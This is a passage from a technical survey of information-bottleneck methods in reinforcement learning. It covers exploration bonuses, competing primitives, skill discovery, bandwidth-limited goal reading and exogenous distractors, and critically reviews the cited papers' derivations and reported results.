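*Curiosity-Bottleneck* (Kim, Nam et al., 2019) trains a network to compress each observation into Z and predict value, or how much reward will follow, from Z. The exploration bonus for an observation is the KL term that measures its compression, the same kind of term that the previous methods penalise.

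The bottleneck penalty measures novelty because training minimises its average over the observations the agent sees. Frequent observations contribute most to that average, so training lowers their penalty most. Rare observations have had little influence on the encoder, so their penalty tends to stay high. Noise does not help to predict value, so the penalty encourages the encoder to discard it, and a familiar room with new noise on the wall should still have a low penalty.

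Kim and colleagues tested the bonus on image classification, a grid world and three hard-exploration Atari games. They report that it measured novelty robustly when distractors were present, while leading exploration methods often degenerated. Its weakness is that a value network can separate relevant from irrelevant detail only once there is some reward to predict, and agents need exploration bonuses most when reward is scarce.

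*Drop-Bottleneck* pursued the same aim of noise-robust exploration with a discrete representation in 2021. Another method from that year replaced the value target altogether.

### Keeping what predicts the next state

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, wanted an agent that explores with no reward from the environment at all. Their target is the next observation. With S and S′ for the encoded current and next observations, and A for the action, the objective is

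maximise I(Z;S′) − βI(S,A;Z)

A convolutional network turns four stacked game images into 512 numbers. A second network combines these with the action and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 128 coordinates of Z. The penalty is the usual KL divergence from a unit Gaussian. Two other terms encourage Z to carry information about S′. One trains a prediction head to predict the next observation's 512 numbers from Z. The other is contrastive and trains the network to pick out the true next observation from among 2,047 others.

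The prediction target is itself the output of a network, so training could make prediction perfect by mapping every observation to the same vector. Bai and colleagues prevent this by encoding the next observation with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, whose weights move 0.1 per cent of the way toward the encoder's current weights at each update. When they removed both the copy and the contrastive term, the representation collapsed in this way.

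The exploration bonus for taking action a in state s is

√KL(p(z|s,a)‖N(0,I))

where N(0,I) is the unit Gaussian. Bai and colleagues justify it through information gain, which is how much a transition would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. They prove that the square root of this gain is proportional to 1/√(N+λ), approximately and for large N, in an environment with finitely many states, where N counts visits to the pair and λ is a constant. In environments with linear dynamics, it matches up to a constant factor a bonus for which others had already proved guarantees.

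These theorems concern the exact information gain, which the program does not compute. Information gain compares predictions across many plausible models, while the program compares one network's output with a fixed Gaussian. A pair that the agent has visited a million times has almost no information gain left, but it can still have a large KL term if predicting the next state requires Z to carry information about the pair. The support for the computed bonus therefore comes from the experiments.

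Bai and colleagues tested Dynamic Bottleneck on 18 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. The agents never received the game score, which was used only for evaluation. They compared Dynamic Bottleneck with a curiosity method called ICM, a method that rewards disagreement among several prediction networks, and a version of Curiosity-Bottleneck.

| Condition | Games in which Dynamic Bottleneck did best |
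|---|---|
| Normal images | 15 of 18 |
| Boxes of random noise over the image | 17 of 18 |
| Noise on every pixel | 15 of 18 |
| Previous action repeated at random, a quarter of the time | 15 of 18 |

The count rises with random boxes because the other methods scored lower, though Dynamic Bottleneck also scored lower in several games. In Breakout the boxes hid the ball, and both Dynamic Bottleneck and ICM failed. Noise on every pixel did little harm to any method. With normal images, Dynamic Bottleneck scored about as well as random play in Solaris, Centipede and TimePilot. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard to explore that was not among the 18, every method scored zero, although the agent with the bottleneck bonus got halfway through the first room.

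The comparison with Curiosity-Bottleneck is weak evidence against that method because Bai and colleagues set its reward to zero, which removes the signal it was designed to use.

An ablation on the game Alien gives the clearest evidence that compression helps. Without the information penalty, the agent did about as well as the full method on normal images but worse on images with random boxes. The measured information in Z rose and then fell during training even without the penalty, but Bai and colleagues found that this drop was not enough to remove the noise.

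The next-state target has a limitation that these tests do not cover. Pure noise in one frame gives no information about the next, so an encoder trained on this objective can drop it without loss. Bai and colleagues motivate their method with clouds that drift at random past a self-driving car. A cloud's current position predicts its next position well, so the objective gives the encoder a reason to keep that information. The value target of Curiosity-Bottleneck would not give it that reason, because clouds do not affect reward.

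### What the three methods compress, and how much

| Method | Compressed input | Target | What earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBot | Goal, with the state free | Reward | Using the goal |
| Curiosity-Bottleneck | Observation | Value | An observation that is costly to encode |
| Dynamic Bottleneck | Observation and action | Next observation | A pair that is costly to encode |

InfoBot has the easiest compression problem, since its Z only has to hold the part of the goal that matters at that moment. Z in Dynamic Bottleneck has to hold everything that helps predict the next image. Their rates would not be comparable even if both papers reported them.

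Neither paper derives a width. Goyal and colleagues report hidden layers of 128 units in the policy and value networks of their maze agent, but not the width of Z. They chose β by trial from 0.005, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1 and 0.9, a 180-fold range, and from 0.01, 0.09 and 0.5 for simulated robots.

Bai and colleagues use a width of 128. Their loss weights the penalty by 0.1 or 0.001, the prediction term by 0.1, and the contrastive term by 0.1 or 0.01. The prediction and contrastive terms both reward information about the next state, so dividing the penalty's weight by the sum of the other two gives a rough equivalent of β, between 0.005 and 0.9. The ablations removed terms from the loss but did not vary the width.

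In the linear analysis, the bonus is proportional to √c, where c is the number of coordinates in Z, so the width affects only the bonus's scale. Going from 128 to 256 coordinates would multiply every bonus by about 1.41, but the program divides bonuses by a running estimate of their standard deviation before training, which cancels a constant factor. The analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer one width to another.

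### Work since 2021

The Atari results date from 2021 and the maze results from 2019, and exploration methods have changed since. But *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called robust exploration in the presence of noisy TVs an open problem. Its method rewards learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions. The agent can't get better at predicting random noise, so noise earns no reward even if it stays in the representation.

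*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reward to filter out noise. It trains five networks to predict the next state and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, every network predicts 0.5 after enough data. Each prediction is wrong, but the networks agree, so the bonus is close to zero. The method also subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already cover, which stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

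The tests covered twelve tasks, five of which had a noisy TV that the agent's own actions triggered. ICM ignores noise that the agent's actions do not influence, so this TV is a harder distractor for it. On three MiniGrid tasks with the TV, including a MultiRoom maze with seven rooms, the success rates of ICM and the methods based on novelty or state entropy fell almost to zero. The new method and Plan2Explore, an older method based on disagreement, kept succeeding. On a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the new method kept nearly all of its coverage with the TV on, while Plan2Explore lost some.

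This differs from what Bai and colleagues found in 2021, when random boxes lowered or destabilised the disagreement method's performance in most games. The two studies used different noise and different representations. The 2021 networks made predictions on features from a fixed, untrained image encoder, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the boxes disrupted the networks' training. The 2026 networks predicted the latent states of a learned world model. None of the six rival methods in the 2026 tests was an information bottleneck, so the tests don't show how Dynamic Bottleneck would cope with noise that the agent triggers. Joseph and colleagues tested their method only with imagined sequences of about 15 steps, and they warn that the computation it needs could become prohibitive over episodes of hundreds of steps.

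Bottlenecks are still used to remove distractors, without an exploration bonus. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two targets from 2019 and 2021 by training a world model to predict both the reward and its own next latent state. The model does not reconstruct the image, which would force it to store the background. Its latent state has a fixed capacity, so storing the background would leave less room for information the task needs. The method achieved the best results to date on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with visual distractors, and also worked on visually complex robot manipulation tasks.

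## Dividing a task among sub-policies that pay for information

InfoBot's KL term shows where the goal matters to the agent. A similar term can determine which of several small policies, called primitives, controls the agent. Each primitive handles part of the task, and hierarchical reinforcement learning usually leaves the choice between them to a high-level controller. The controller has to choose well in every state, so it can fail in a new environment even where the primitives would still work. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (Goyal, Sodhani et al., 2019) removes the controller. Each primitive is penalized for the information it takes from the state, and the one that takes the most information acts.

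### The selection rule

Each of the K primitives has its own encoder, which turns the state s into a bottleneck Zₖ, and its own decoder, which turns Zₖ into an action. The price that primitive k pays in state s is the usual variational penalty with a unit Gaussian prior:

Lₖ = KL(p(zₖ|s)‖N(0,I))

InfoBot charges only for the goal and leaves the state free, while here the state itself carries the charge. A softmax turns the prices into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

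αₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

The program can pick the primitive with the largest weight, draw one at random according to the weights, or mix their actions. It also splits the reward r by the same weights, so primitive k receives αₖr. Each primitive then has the objective

Jₖ = E[αₖr] − β₁Lₖ − β₂C, where C = Σ αₖLₖ

The first penalty charges the primitive for its own information. The second, C, is the weighted average of all the prices, and Goyal and colleagues added it so that a single primitive would not take over in every state. Its effect is easier to see in another form. Taking the logarithm of the weight formula gives

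Lₖ = log αₖ + LSE

where LSE is the log-sum-exp of the prices, log Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ). Multiplying by αₖ and summing over the primitives gives

C = Σ αₖ log αₖ + LSE = LSE − H(α)

LSE exceeds the largest price by at most log K. H(α), the entropy of the weights, is highest when all the primitives have equal weight. Minimising C therefore lowers the largest price and spreads control more evenly.

Suppose two primitives use 1 and 3 nats of information. The exponentials of these values are 2.72 and 20.09, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and C is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 3 = 2.76. The second form gives the same result, 3.13 − 0.37 = 2.76.

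| Prices in nats | Weights | LSE | H(α) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 3.13 | 0.37 | 2.76 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 2.86 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The second row has a higher C than the first, although the primitives take in less information in total. When one primitive dominates, C gives the other primitive a small incentive to take in more information, which helps keep it in use.

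### Whether a primitive can take too much

The selection rule favours primitives that use more information about the state, whether or not that information is useful. Suppose the first primitive increases its information use from 1 to 3 nats at a step where the reward is 1. Its share of the reward rises from 0.12 to 0.50. Goyal and colleagues chose β₁ and β₂ from 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009. Even at 0.009, the added penalty is only about 0.02, which would not prevent the change because the primitive gains 0.38 in reward.

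They are more effective over a whole episode, because the agent is penalized for information at every step and the MiniGrid tasks give a reward only at the end. Two extra nats at each of 50 steps would add about 1 to the total penalty, which is more than the gain. An encoder that took the extra information only near the reward would avoid most of this penalty.

The information penalty also includes any constant offset from the prior, which carries no information about the state. Training tends to remove such offsets from an ordinary bottleneck, but here an offset increases the primitive's weight.

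A primitive that takes control in states where it acts badly lowers the total reward, including its own share, which gives it some reason not to. Beyond that, much depends on how the program trains the primitives. The paper gives each primitive its own objective but also describes maximising a single J(θ) over all the parameters. If the program adds the K objectives together, the shares sum to the whole reward, so changing the split gains nothing. Extra information then justifies its penalty only if it leads to better actions. But the primitives would no longer compete for reward, and Goyal and colleagues credit that competition, together with the bottleneck, for making them specialise. They don't prove that training divides the states usefully, so the evidence for it is experimental.

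### Tests in grid worlds and an ant maze

Goyal and colleagues averaged every result over five random seeds. Three of their tasks were in MiniGrid, where the agent saw a written instruction and the 4 by 4 block of squares in front of it. It earned a reward of 1 if it finished within 500 steps. In Pickup, the agent had to fetch a named object. In Unlock, it had to find the key that matched a door. UnlockPickup combined the two, with the object behind the locked door.

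Goyal and colleagues first trained two primitives on Pickup and then retrained them on Unlock, which took substantially less experience than retraining an ordinary A2C policy. In a second test, they copied the two Pickup primitives and trained all four on Unlock. The four also learned faster than the baselines. Finally, they trained primitives on UnlockPickup and ran them on Pickup and Unlock without further training. The primitives were active in both tasks, which they attribute to a spatial division of the work.

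The clearest numbers come from a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Goyal and colleagues first trained one policy to walk on open ground, then made four copies of it and trained them together to reach a goal drawn at random from 3 or 10 locations. The baselines had the same pretraining. Two of them, MLSH and the explicit high-level policy, use a central controller to choose among sub-policies. Another, Option-Critic, learns its sub-policies, called options, together with the policy that chooses among them.

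| Method | Success, 3 goals | Success, 10 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 11% | 4% |
| Option-Critic | 18% | 7% |
| Explicit high-level policy | 21% | 11% |
| MLSH | 32% | 5% |
| Competing primitives | 68% | 40% |

The gap is far larger than the variation across seeds, which was 3 points for the competing primitives and at most 10 for any baseline. The results are good evidence that the whole design transfers better than these controllers. They are weaker evidence that the information penalties help, because none of the main comparisons keeps the competing primitives but sets the penalties to zero, as InfoBot's control did.

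Some evidence suggests that the primitives specialise. In one test, a simulated two-legged character imitated eight recorded human movements, including walks, jumps and flips. The states in which each of its four primitives was active formed distinct clusters. In another test, all eight primitives stayed in use on a mixture of four tasks.

### Two sizes set by hand

This design requires choosing the width of each bottleneck and the number of primitives. Goyal and colleagues used two, four or eight primitives, depending on the experiment. They do not state the width directly, but the value network for MiniGrid takes 320 numbers, made up of Z and a 128-number memory of past observations, so Z probably has 192 coordinates.

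The objective determines neither the number of bottleneck coordinates nor the number of primitives. A primitive that ignores the state adds no penalty, just like an unused coordinate. If a third primitive with a penalty of 0 joins two with penalties of 1 and 3 nats, C falls from 2.76 to 2.65. The only drawback of an extra primitive is more computation, since the program samples an action from every primitive at every step.

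### Skills learned through a bottleneck

Many later methods replace the separate primitives with a single policy π(a|s,z), where z is a label that stays fixed for many steps. Each value of z is a skill, so the size of z is either its width or the number of values it can take.

Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, learn such a variable without any reward from the environment. They first train a low-level controller to move a robot's state in whatever direction a command G specifies. One policy then issues commands to generate varied trajectories, an encoder compresses each trajectory into Z, and a second policy learns to reproduce the commands from Z. The objective is

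maximise I(Z;Gₜ|Sₜ) − βI(Z;S₀,…,S_T)

The method compresses the trajectory of states into a representation that predicts the command. Across four simulated robots, it scored higher than three earlier skill-discovery methods with the same low-level controller on measures of how clearly the skills differ. It also learned to reach goals more effectively when another policy chose among the skills.

Kim and colleagues set the width to 2 for most experiments and to 1 for one in which the ant learned to turn. A width of 2 suits a robot that moves across a plane, and the measures for the ant used only its position in that plane. Kim and colleagues did not derive either width from the objective.

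Another approach is to penalise the number of bits needed to describe a recorded trajectory as a sequence of skills. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, minimise

(average number of skills per trajectory) × H(Z)

subject to a limit on how badly the skills reproduce the data. The penalty discourages both very short skills and a large set of rarely used ones. In a test on sequences of six coloured patterns, of three kinds, the shortest possible code was 6.32 nats on average. Their method reached 6.34, compared with 7.58 for the same model without the penalty. On recordings of an agent collecting objects, it found the boundaries between objects with a precision of 0.90, while the best rival reached 0.27.

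This method can reduce the number of skills during training. The designer sets a maximum K, and the program then discards any skill whose frequency is below a threshold. But the objective counts only the bits needed to encode the skill sequence. Jiang and colleagues leave counting the bits needed to store the skills for future work.

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) counts the bits needed to store skills built as phrases of simpler ones. With 16 basic skills and 8 possible phrase lengths, a phrase of three basic skills takes 3 × 4 + 3 = 15 bits to store. Spread over ten successful trajectories, that is 1.5 bits each, so adding the phrase is worthwhile only if it shortens the average description of a trajectory by more than 1.5 bits. The data then determine the number of phrases, though the designer still chooses the basic skills.

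### How many skills, and how wide

In most recent work, the designer still chooses the size in advance or tries several values. In *VendiRL*, Lintunen (2025) says users must supply the right number of skills from prior knowledge, and proposes using similarity scores between pairs of skills to measure how many are distinct. By this measure, eight untrained skills counted as about 2.6 distinct ones, and eight trained skills as about 7.6. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), the method generally divided recordings into skills best when the designer's chosen number of skills was close to the true number. Of the three widths compared in *SkillFM* (2026), which generates skills for language-model agents, 2,560 gave the highest overall success, but 512 did better on unseen tasks.

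*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a limit of |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, for methods that maximise the information between a skill and the states it visits. At the optimum, every skill in use has the same KL divergence from the average distribution over states. That average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the shared divergence is one more unknown. Each skill gives one equation, so |S| skills determine all the unknowns. The limit can fail if additional skills happen to have exactly the same divergence.

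These methods may find far too few policies to cover every task. With ten states and four actions, up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies can each be best for some reward, but these methods find at most ten. The limit also gives little guidance for robots, whose states are continuous. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a continuous space, the information that skills can carry about future states may be unbounded, in which case no finite number of skills could carry all of it.

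None of these methods derives a bottleneck width. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) show in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* that the information a planner needs about the state depends on the length of its skills. They group states if every skill earns the same expected reward from them and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. They prove that joining skills end to end never requires a finer grouping and can allow a coarser one.

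To test this, they limited the state representation with bounded means and fixed noise, so that d coordinates carry at most

(d/2) log₂(1 + M²/σ²) bits

where M is the bound on each mean and σ the noise. With M = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 3.3 bits per coordinate. When they tightened the limit in two maze tasks, planning with 5-step skills failed first and planning with 20-step skills failed last. In the ant maze, a representation for 20-step skills carried about 56 bits and gave the ant's position more accurately than a 121-bit representation for 5-step skills. The 121-bit representation also had less noise, so skill length was not the only difference between them. At equal numbers of bits, however, longer skills also kept more information about position and less about the joints. Huang and colleagues fixed d before training, and the formula limits the rate only once d is known.

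## Deciding when to read the goal

The penalties described so far apply after a network has read its input. InfoBot, for example, reads the goal at every step and then limits how much of it reaches Z. This doesn't reduce the computation or communication needed to read the input, which can be large when the input comes from a planning program or another agent's messages. An encoder that reads everything may also compress unfamiliar goals badly. In *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Goyal and colleagues therefore have the agent decide whether to read an input before seeing it. The agent always has the standard input S, such as its view of a maze, and chooses whether to read the privileged input G, which takes more resources to obtain.

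This method predicts, from the state alone, whether the goal is worth reading. Tiwari and colleagues list it under "predicting the goal", which is misleading because no part of it predicts the goal.

### Reading with a chosen probability

A small network takes S and outputs a number d between 0 and 1. With probability d, the program reads G, and an encoder without noise computes Z = f(S,G). Otherwise the program draws Z from the prior, a unit Gaussian, and never looks at G. The decoder receives S and Z in both cases and chooses the action. The distribution of Z is a mixture:

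p(z|s,g) = d δ(z − f(s,g)) + (1 − d) q(z)

Here δ is a point mass, which puts all its probability on one value, and q is the prior. Goyal and colleagues call d the "channel capacity". In information theory that term means the largest number of bits a channel can carry, but d is only the probability of reading the input.

A variant that worked better in the paper's tests restricts a network output to between −2 and 2 and passes it through a sigmoid function. The access probability therefore always lies between about 0.12 and 0.88, so the agent sometimes reads the goal in a plain corridor and sometimes misses it at a junction.

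### What makes the penalty finite

Training uses the same objective as InfoBot, with the KL divergence from the prior as the penalty. Here that divergence is infinite whenever d is above zero, because the point mass puts probability d on a single value to which a continuous prior gives probability zero. Proposition 1 in the paper nevertheless gives a finite expression:

−d log d + (1 − d)[log q(f) − log(d q(f) + 1 − d)]

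where q(f) is the prior's density at the encoder's output. The appendix derives it by treating draws from the prior and the point f separately. For draws from the prior it ignores the point mass, which is correct, because such a draw almost never lands exactly on f. At f the point mass has infinite density, but the derivation gives it a density of 1, as if the encoder's output were spread evenly over a region of volume 1. This approximation makes the formula finite.

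The derivation also contains two reversals. It uses d as the weight on the prior, although d is the probability of reading in the mixture above. It also subtracts the logarithm of the mixture from that of the prior, while the KL divergence requires the opposite. With both corrected and the density of 1 kept, the result is

(1 − d) log(1 − d) + d[log(d + (1 − d) q(f)) − log q(f)]

The penalty is zero if the agent never reads the goal and −log q(f) if it always does. When q(f) is small, the penalty is roughly d times a fixed amount per reading, which is a sensible way to penalize access.

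The two reversals nearly cancel in their effect on d, so the printed formula also discourages reading the goal. They don't cancel for the encoder. Minimising the printed formula pushes f towards values that are unlikely under the prior, whereas a KL penalty should push it towards likely ones. The paper does not say whether the training code has the same reversals.

The density of 1 also makes the penalty depend on the width of Z. Under a unit Gaussian, −log q(f) is 0.92 nats per coordinate plus half the squared length of f. With the paper's width of 64, the penalty for each reading is at least 59 nats. Doubling the width would add at least another 59, even though the goal contains no more information. This increase is a side effect of the approximation and gives no guidance on how wide Z should be.

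The erasure channel, a standard model in information theory, gives a better idea of the true rate. It delivers a symbol intact with probability d and otherwise delivers nothing, so it carries at most d times the bits in a symbol. The same limit applies here because a draw from the prior contains no information about G. If the goal is one of four equally likely rooms and the agent reads it with probability 0.25, Z carries at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits about it. The true rate is therefore finite when the goal has finitely many values, and the infinite part of the KL divergence comes entirely from the mismatch with the prior. If the goal has continuous coordinates, a perfect reading can carry unlimited information, so a low d does not limit the rate.

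### Tests in mazes

The main test used the MultiRoom and FindObj mazes from the InfoBot experiments, with the agent's relative distance to the goal as the privileged input. Agents were trained on small mazes and tested on larger ones. Goyal and colleagues compared the method with InfoBot and three other agents. One always read the goal without a penalty, one read it at random about half the time, and one had an extra action that revealed the goal for a small negative reward. The table shows success rates averaged over five random seeds.

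| Agent | 6 rooms, size 6 | 12 rooms, size 10 | FindObj, size 7 | FindObj, size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads | 66% | 49% | 40% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 72% | 55% | 46% | 22% |
| Reads at random | 60% | 41% | 38% | 12% |
| Pays to read | 57% | 43% | 39% | 16% |
| Bandwidth bottleneck | 82% | 60% | 64% | 52% |

The bandwidth bottleneck did best in every column, but its FindObj margin over InfoBot is doubtful. In the InfoBot paper, InfoBot did better on both FindObj sizes than any agent in this table. Its scores here are close to those the paper reported with the penalty switched off. The two set-ups may differ, for instance in how much of the maze the agent sees, but the InfoBot baseline here was probably weaker than it could have been.

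Goyal and colleagues also measured where the agents read the goal. Near junctions and doorways the figure was 76 per cent for the bandwidth bottleneck, 62 per cent for the agent penalised for reading, and 60 per cent for InfoBot. These seem to be shares of all readings. InfoBot reads at every step, so its 60 per cent would then be the share of steps spent near junctions. If the bandwidth bottleneck agent's steps were distributed in the same way, it read the goal about twice as often per step near junctions as elsewhere, which is a real preference but much weaker than reading only at doorways.

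### Planners, messages and memory

In another maze, the privileged input was the output of a planner, which used a pretrained model of the environment to simulate several possible routes. Running the planner at every step would have taken a lot of computation. The agent made 72 per cent of its planner calls near junctions and 28 per cent in hallways. Goyal and colleagues don't report how much time the agent spent in each place, so it is hard to tell how selectively it called the planner.

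The communication experiment used a cooperative task in which each agent has a private goal and must reach a landmark, sometimes with the help of others. An agent's own state was the standard input, and information from other agents was the privileged input. The table gives the final distance from the landmark, with the share of steps on which agents read the others' information in brackets.

| Method | 6 agents | 10 agents |
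|---|---|---|
| Always communicates | 4.85 (100%) | 5.44 (100%) |
| Communicates at random | 4.95 (50%) | 5.65 (50%) |
| InfoBot | 4.81 (100%) | 5.32 (100%) |
| Bandwidth bottleneck | 4.72 (23%) | 5.22 (34%) |

The distances were only 3 to 4 per cent shorter than with constant communication, so the main gain is the reduction in messages. But dropping half the messages at random made the distances only 2 to 4 per cent longer. Messages seem to matter little in this task, so it is easy to send fewer of them.

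The memory test used a neural Turing machine, a network that can write to and read from an external store, to copy sequences. The bandwidth bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary version while reading the store 32 per cent of the time. In an image classifier that looks at six small regions in turn, the privileged input was the information accumulated from earlier regions. The classifier's error fell from 1.55 to 1.42 per cent on handwritten digits and from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent on a version with added clutter.

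Goyal and colleagues also report the average information in Z. In a navigation task it was 3.92 bits when the agent read the goal 20 per cent of the time, compared with 4.45 bits for InfoBot. A version that learned the access probability by REINFORCE, a trial-and-error gradient estimate, read the goal 74 per cent of the time and had 5.34 bits in Z. They say only that they measured the KL divergence numerically. With 64 coordinates and 20 per cent access, the corrected formula gives at least 16 bits, so they probably calculated the reported figures differently.

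None of these measurements helps determine the bottleneck's width, because an agent that reads the goal on a fifth of its steps could store it in either 6 or 600 coordinates. Goyal and colleagues set the width to 64 and varied only β, over five values from 0.001 to 0.09.

Later work also addresses when to gather information. *CaRT* (2025) trains language-model agents to choose at each step between seeking more information and giving a final answer, weighing accuracy against a penalty for continuing. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) estimates how much a piece of information adds to the value of a later decision and credits that amount to the earlier action that obtained it. Because this estimate is in units of reward, it doesn't need a β to convert from nats.

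### Compressing the goal itself

Other methods read the goal every time but replace it with a learned code. Much of this work concerns offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach many goals from recorded data alone. *HIQL* (2023) uses a high-level policy to choose a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy to choose the actions that reach it. Predicting a whole image of the subgoal would be hard, so the high-level policy predicts a code φ taken from inside the value network. On two kitchen manipulation datasets, HIQL scored 65 and 68 with the code, and 46 and 37 without it. In ant mazes, the code made no consistent difference.

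The paper proves that in a deterministic environment, if the optimal value can be computed from the state and φ(g), the optimal action can be too, because the agent can compare the values of the possible next states using the same φ(g). In practice, however, HIQL computes the code from both the goal and the current state, so the code changes with the state and the proof no longer applies.

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show what can go wrong. Suppose an agent on a number line can step left or right. A code that contains only the distance to the goal gives the exact value of every state, but goals one step to the left and one step to the right get the same code. They define a code as action-sufficient if

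I(A;G|S,Z) = 0

where A is the optimal action. The goal then adds nothing about the best action once the agent knows the state and the code. If this quantity is above zero, no policy that uses the code can match the optimal one exactly, however much data it has.

They measured it exactly in a 4 by 4 grid world with two cubes, using 2,000 random codes and four hand-made ones. Success correlated much more closely with action sufficiency than with the ability to predict value. A code that kept only the signs of the displacements (left or right, up or down) lost almost no information about the action but much of the information about value.

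Hyeon and colleagues' remedy is to train the code together with the low-level policy, so that the code learns to predict actions. On a robot task with three cubes, the success rate was 41 per cent with this code, compared with 16 per cent with a value-based code and 23 per cent with the raw goal. With camera images of cubes, it was 53 per cent, compared with 5 per cent with the value-based code. The method has no penalty on information. The code's width was 10, and they report no other widths.

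Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how many steps it takes to reach it from every state. They prove that this description is enough for optimal behaviour and unaffected by irrelevant noise in the observation. In practice, a network learns to represent the goal as a vector of 256 numbers (64 in the simplest mazes), and the inner product of this vector with a state vector approximates a transformed distance.

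Their comparisons include a direct test of an information penalty on goals. The bottleneck version encodes the goal as a Gaussian with the usual KL penalty, with β set to 0.001 or 0.003, whichever worked better. These are average success rates over 13 tasks with three learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Raw goal | Information bottleneck | Distance-based code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 34% | 35% | 41% |
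| CRL | 33% | 3% | 39% |
| GCFBC | 20% | 12% | 23% |

The bottleneck also did worse than the raw goal on all seven tasks with camera images. Some of that loss comes from processing the state and goal images separately, which by itself reduced success to zero on two puzzle tasks.

These results are evidence against penalising a code that depends only on the goal, but weaker evidence against InfoBot or the bandwidth bottleneck, whose encoders also receive the state. *DAGR* (2026) also makes the goal code depend on the state. At a junction, such a code only has to record which way to turn, whereas a fixed code has to hold the information needed in every state.

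Goal codes may matter less than this work assumes, at least in mazes. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned distances with exact ones, then with a table of random numbers that identified the goal's cell but contained no distances. In a large ant maze, the success rates were 32 per cent with the learned code, 30 with the exact one and 32 with the random one. Applying the same kind of random code to the agent's current state, rather than to the goal, raised success by about 40 percentage points. Narrowing the goal input made no discernible difference, although the uncertainty was around 10 points either way. The tests covered only navigation from state vectors.

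These codes have 256 numbers, which makes them wider than an ant-maze observation, which has only 29, including two for the agent's position. Sakib and colleagues took the widths from Park and colleagues to keep the comparison fair. The random code carries no more information than the identity of a maze cell, which would be 6 bits in a maze of 64 cells.

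## Keeping only what bears on the task

An agent's goal is usually a small part of its input, and much of the observation may have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment by Islam and colleagues, a camera recorded a robot arm moving among nine positions on a grid, along with a television playing a video behind it and lights flashing nearby. Identifying the arm's position takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the video has 1,000 frames, identifying the current one takes another 10 bits, so a summary that captured both would use about three quarters of its bits on the television.

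### Exogenous information

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave a formal definition of this kind of clutter, which they call exogenous. The hidden state of the environment has an endogenous part s, such as the arm's position, and an exogenous part ξ, such as the video frame. The two parts change independently:

P(s′,ξ′|s,ξ,a) = P(s′|s,a) P(ξ′|ξ)

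The action a appears only in the first factor, so the agent cannot influence the video. The video does not move the arm, and the reward does not depend on ξ. Efroni and colleagues also assume that each observation can come from only one combination of s and ξ. An encoder could then recover s from a single image, although in practice a moving background can hide the arm.

Earlier algorithms with proven guarantees could handle measurement error, but a video is harder because each frame depends on the one before. An algorithm that treats every combination of position and frame as a state has 9,000 states to explore instead of nine.

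### Three meanings of "relevant"

Whether an encoder keeps the video depends on its training target. Suppose the arm earns reward for touching a marker that is in a new place in each episode. The table shows what an encoder has to keep under three common targets.

| Target | Arm position | Marker | Video frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward or value | Yes | Yes | No |
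| Action taken | Yes | No | No |

Predicting the next observation is the weakest test here because it rewards the encoder for keeping the video, as it does with drifting clouds. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) used video backgrounds whose frame number goes up by one at each step, so a network that stores the frame can predict the next background exactly. Efroni and colleagues describe the consequence for an agent walking past a pond. HOMER, an exploration algorithm that learns states by distinguishing real transitions from fake ones, can use the ducks on the pond to make that distinction, so it creates a separate state for each arrangement of ducks.

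Training the encoder to predict reward removes the ducks and the video, but it has the same weakness as Curiosity-Bottleneck when reward is scarce. If the reward is the same everywhere, the encoder can merge all the states, which makes exploration harder.

The third target uses inverse dynamics, in which a network predicts the action taken between two consecutive observations. The video does not help with this, so the encoder can ignore it, but it can also ignore the marker, which the arm cannot move either. The encoder can even lose track of things the agent controls. Suppose an agent on a ring of nine positions can move left, move right or stay. The position's remainder after division by three is enough to identify every action, because it goes down by one, up by one or stays the same, but positions 1, 4 and 7 all have the same remainder.

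Observations more steps apart remove this ambiguity. If the agent is four positions to the right after four steps, its first action must have been a step right. The remainders alone cannot distinguish four positions to the right from one to the right or two to the left. Efroni and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that tries many sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict, from the final image, which sequence produced it. If the classifier cannot distinguish two sequences, they probably ended in the same endogenous state, and the algorithm discards one.

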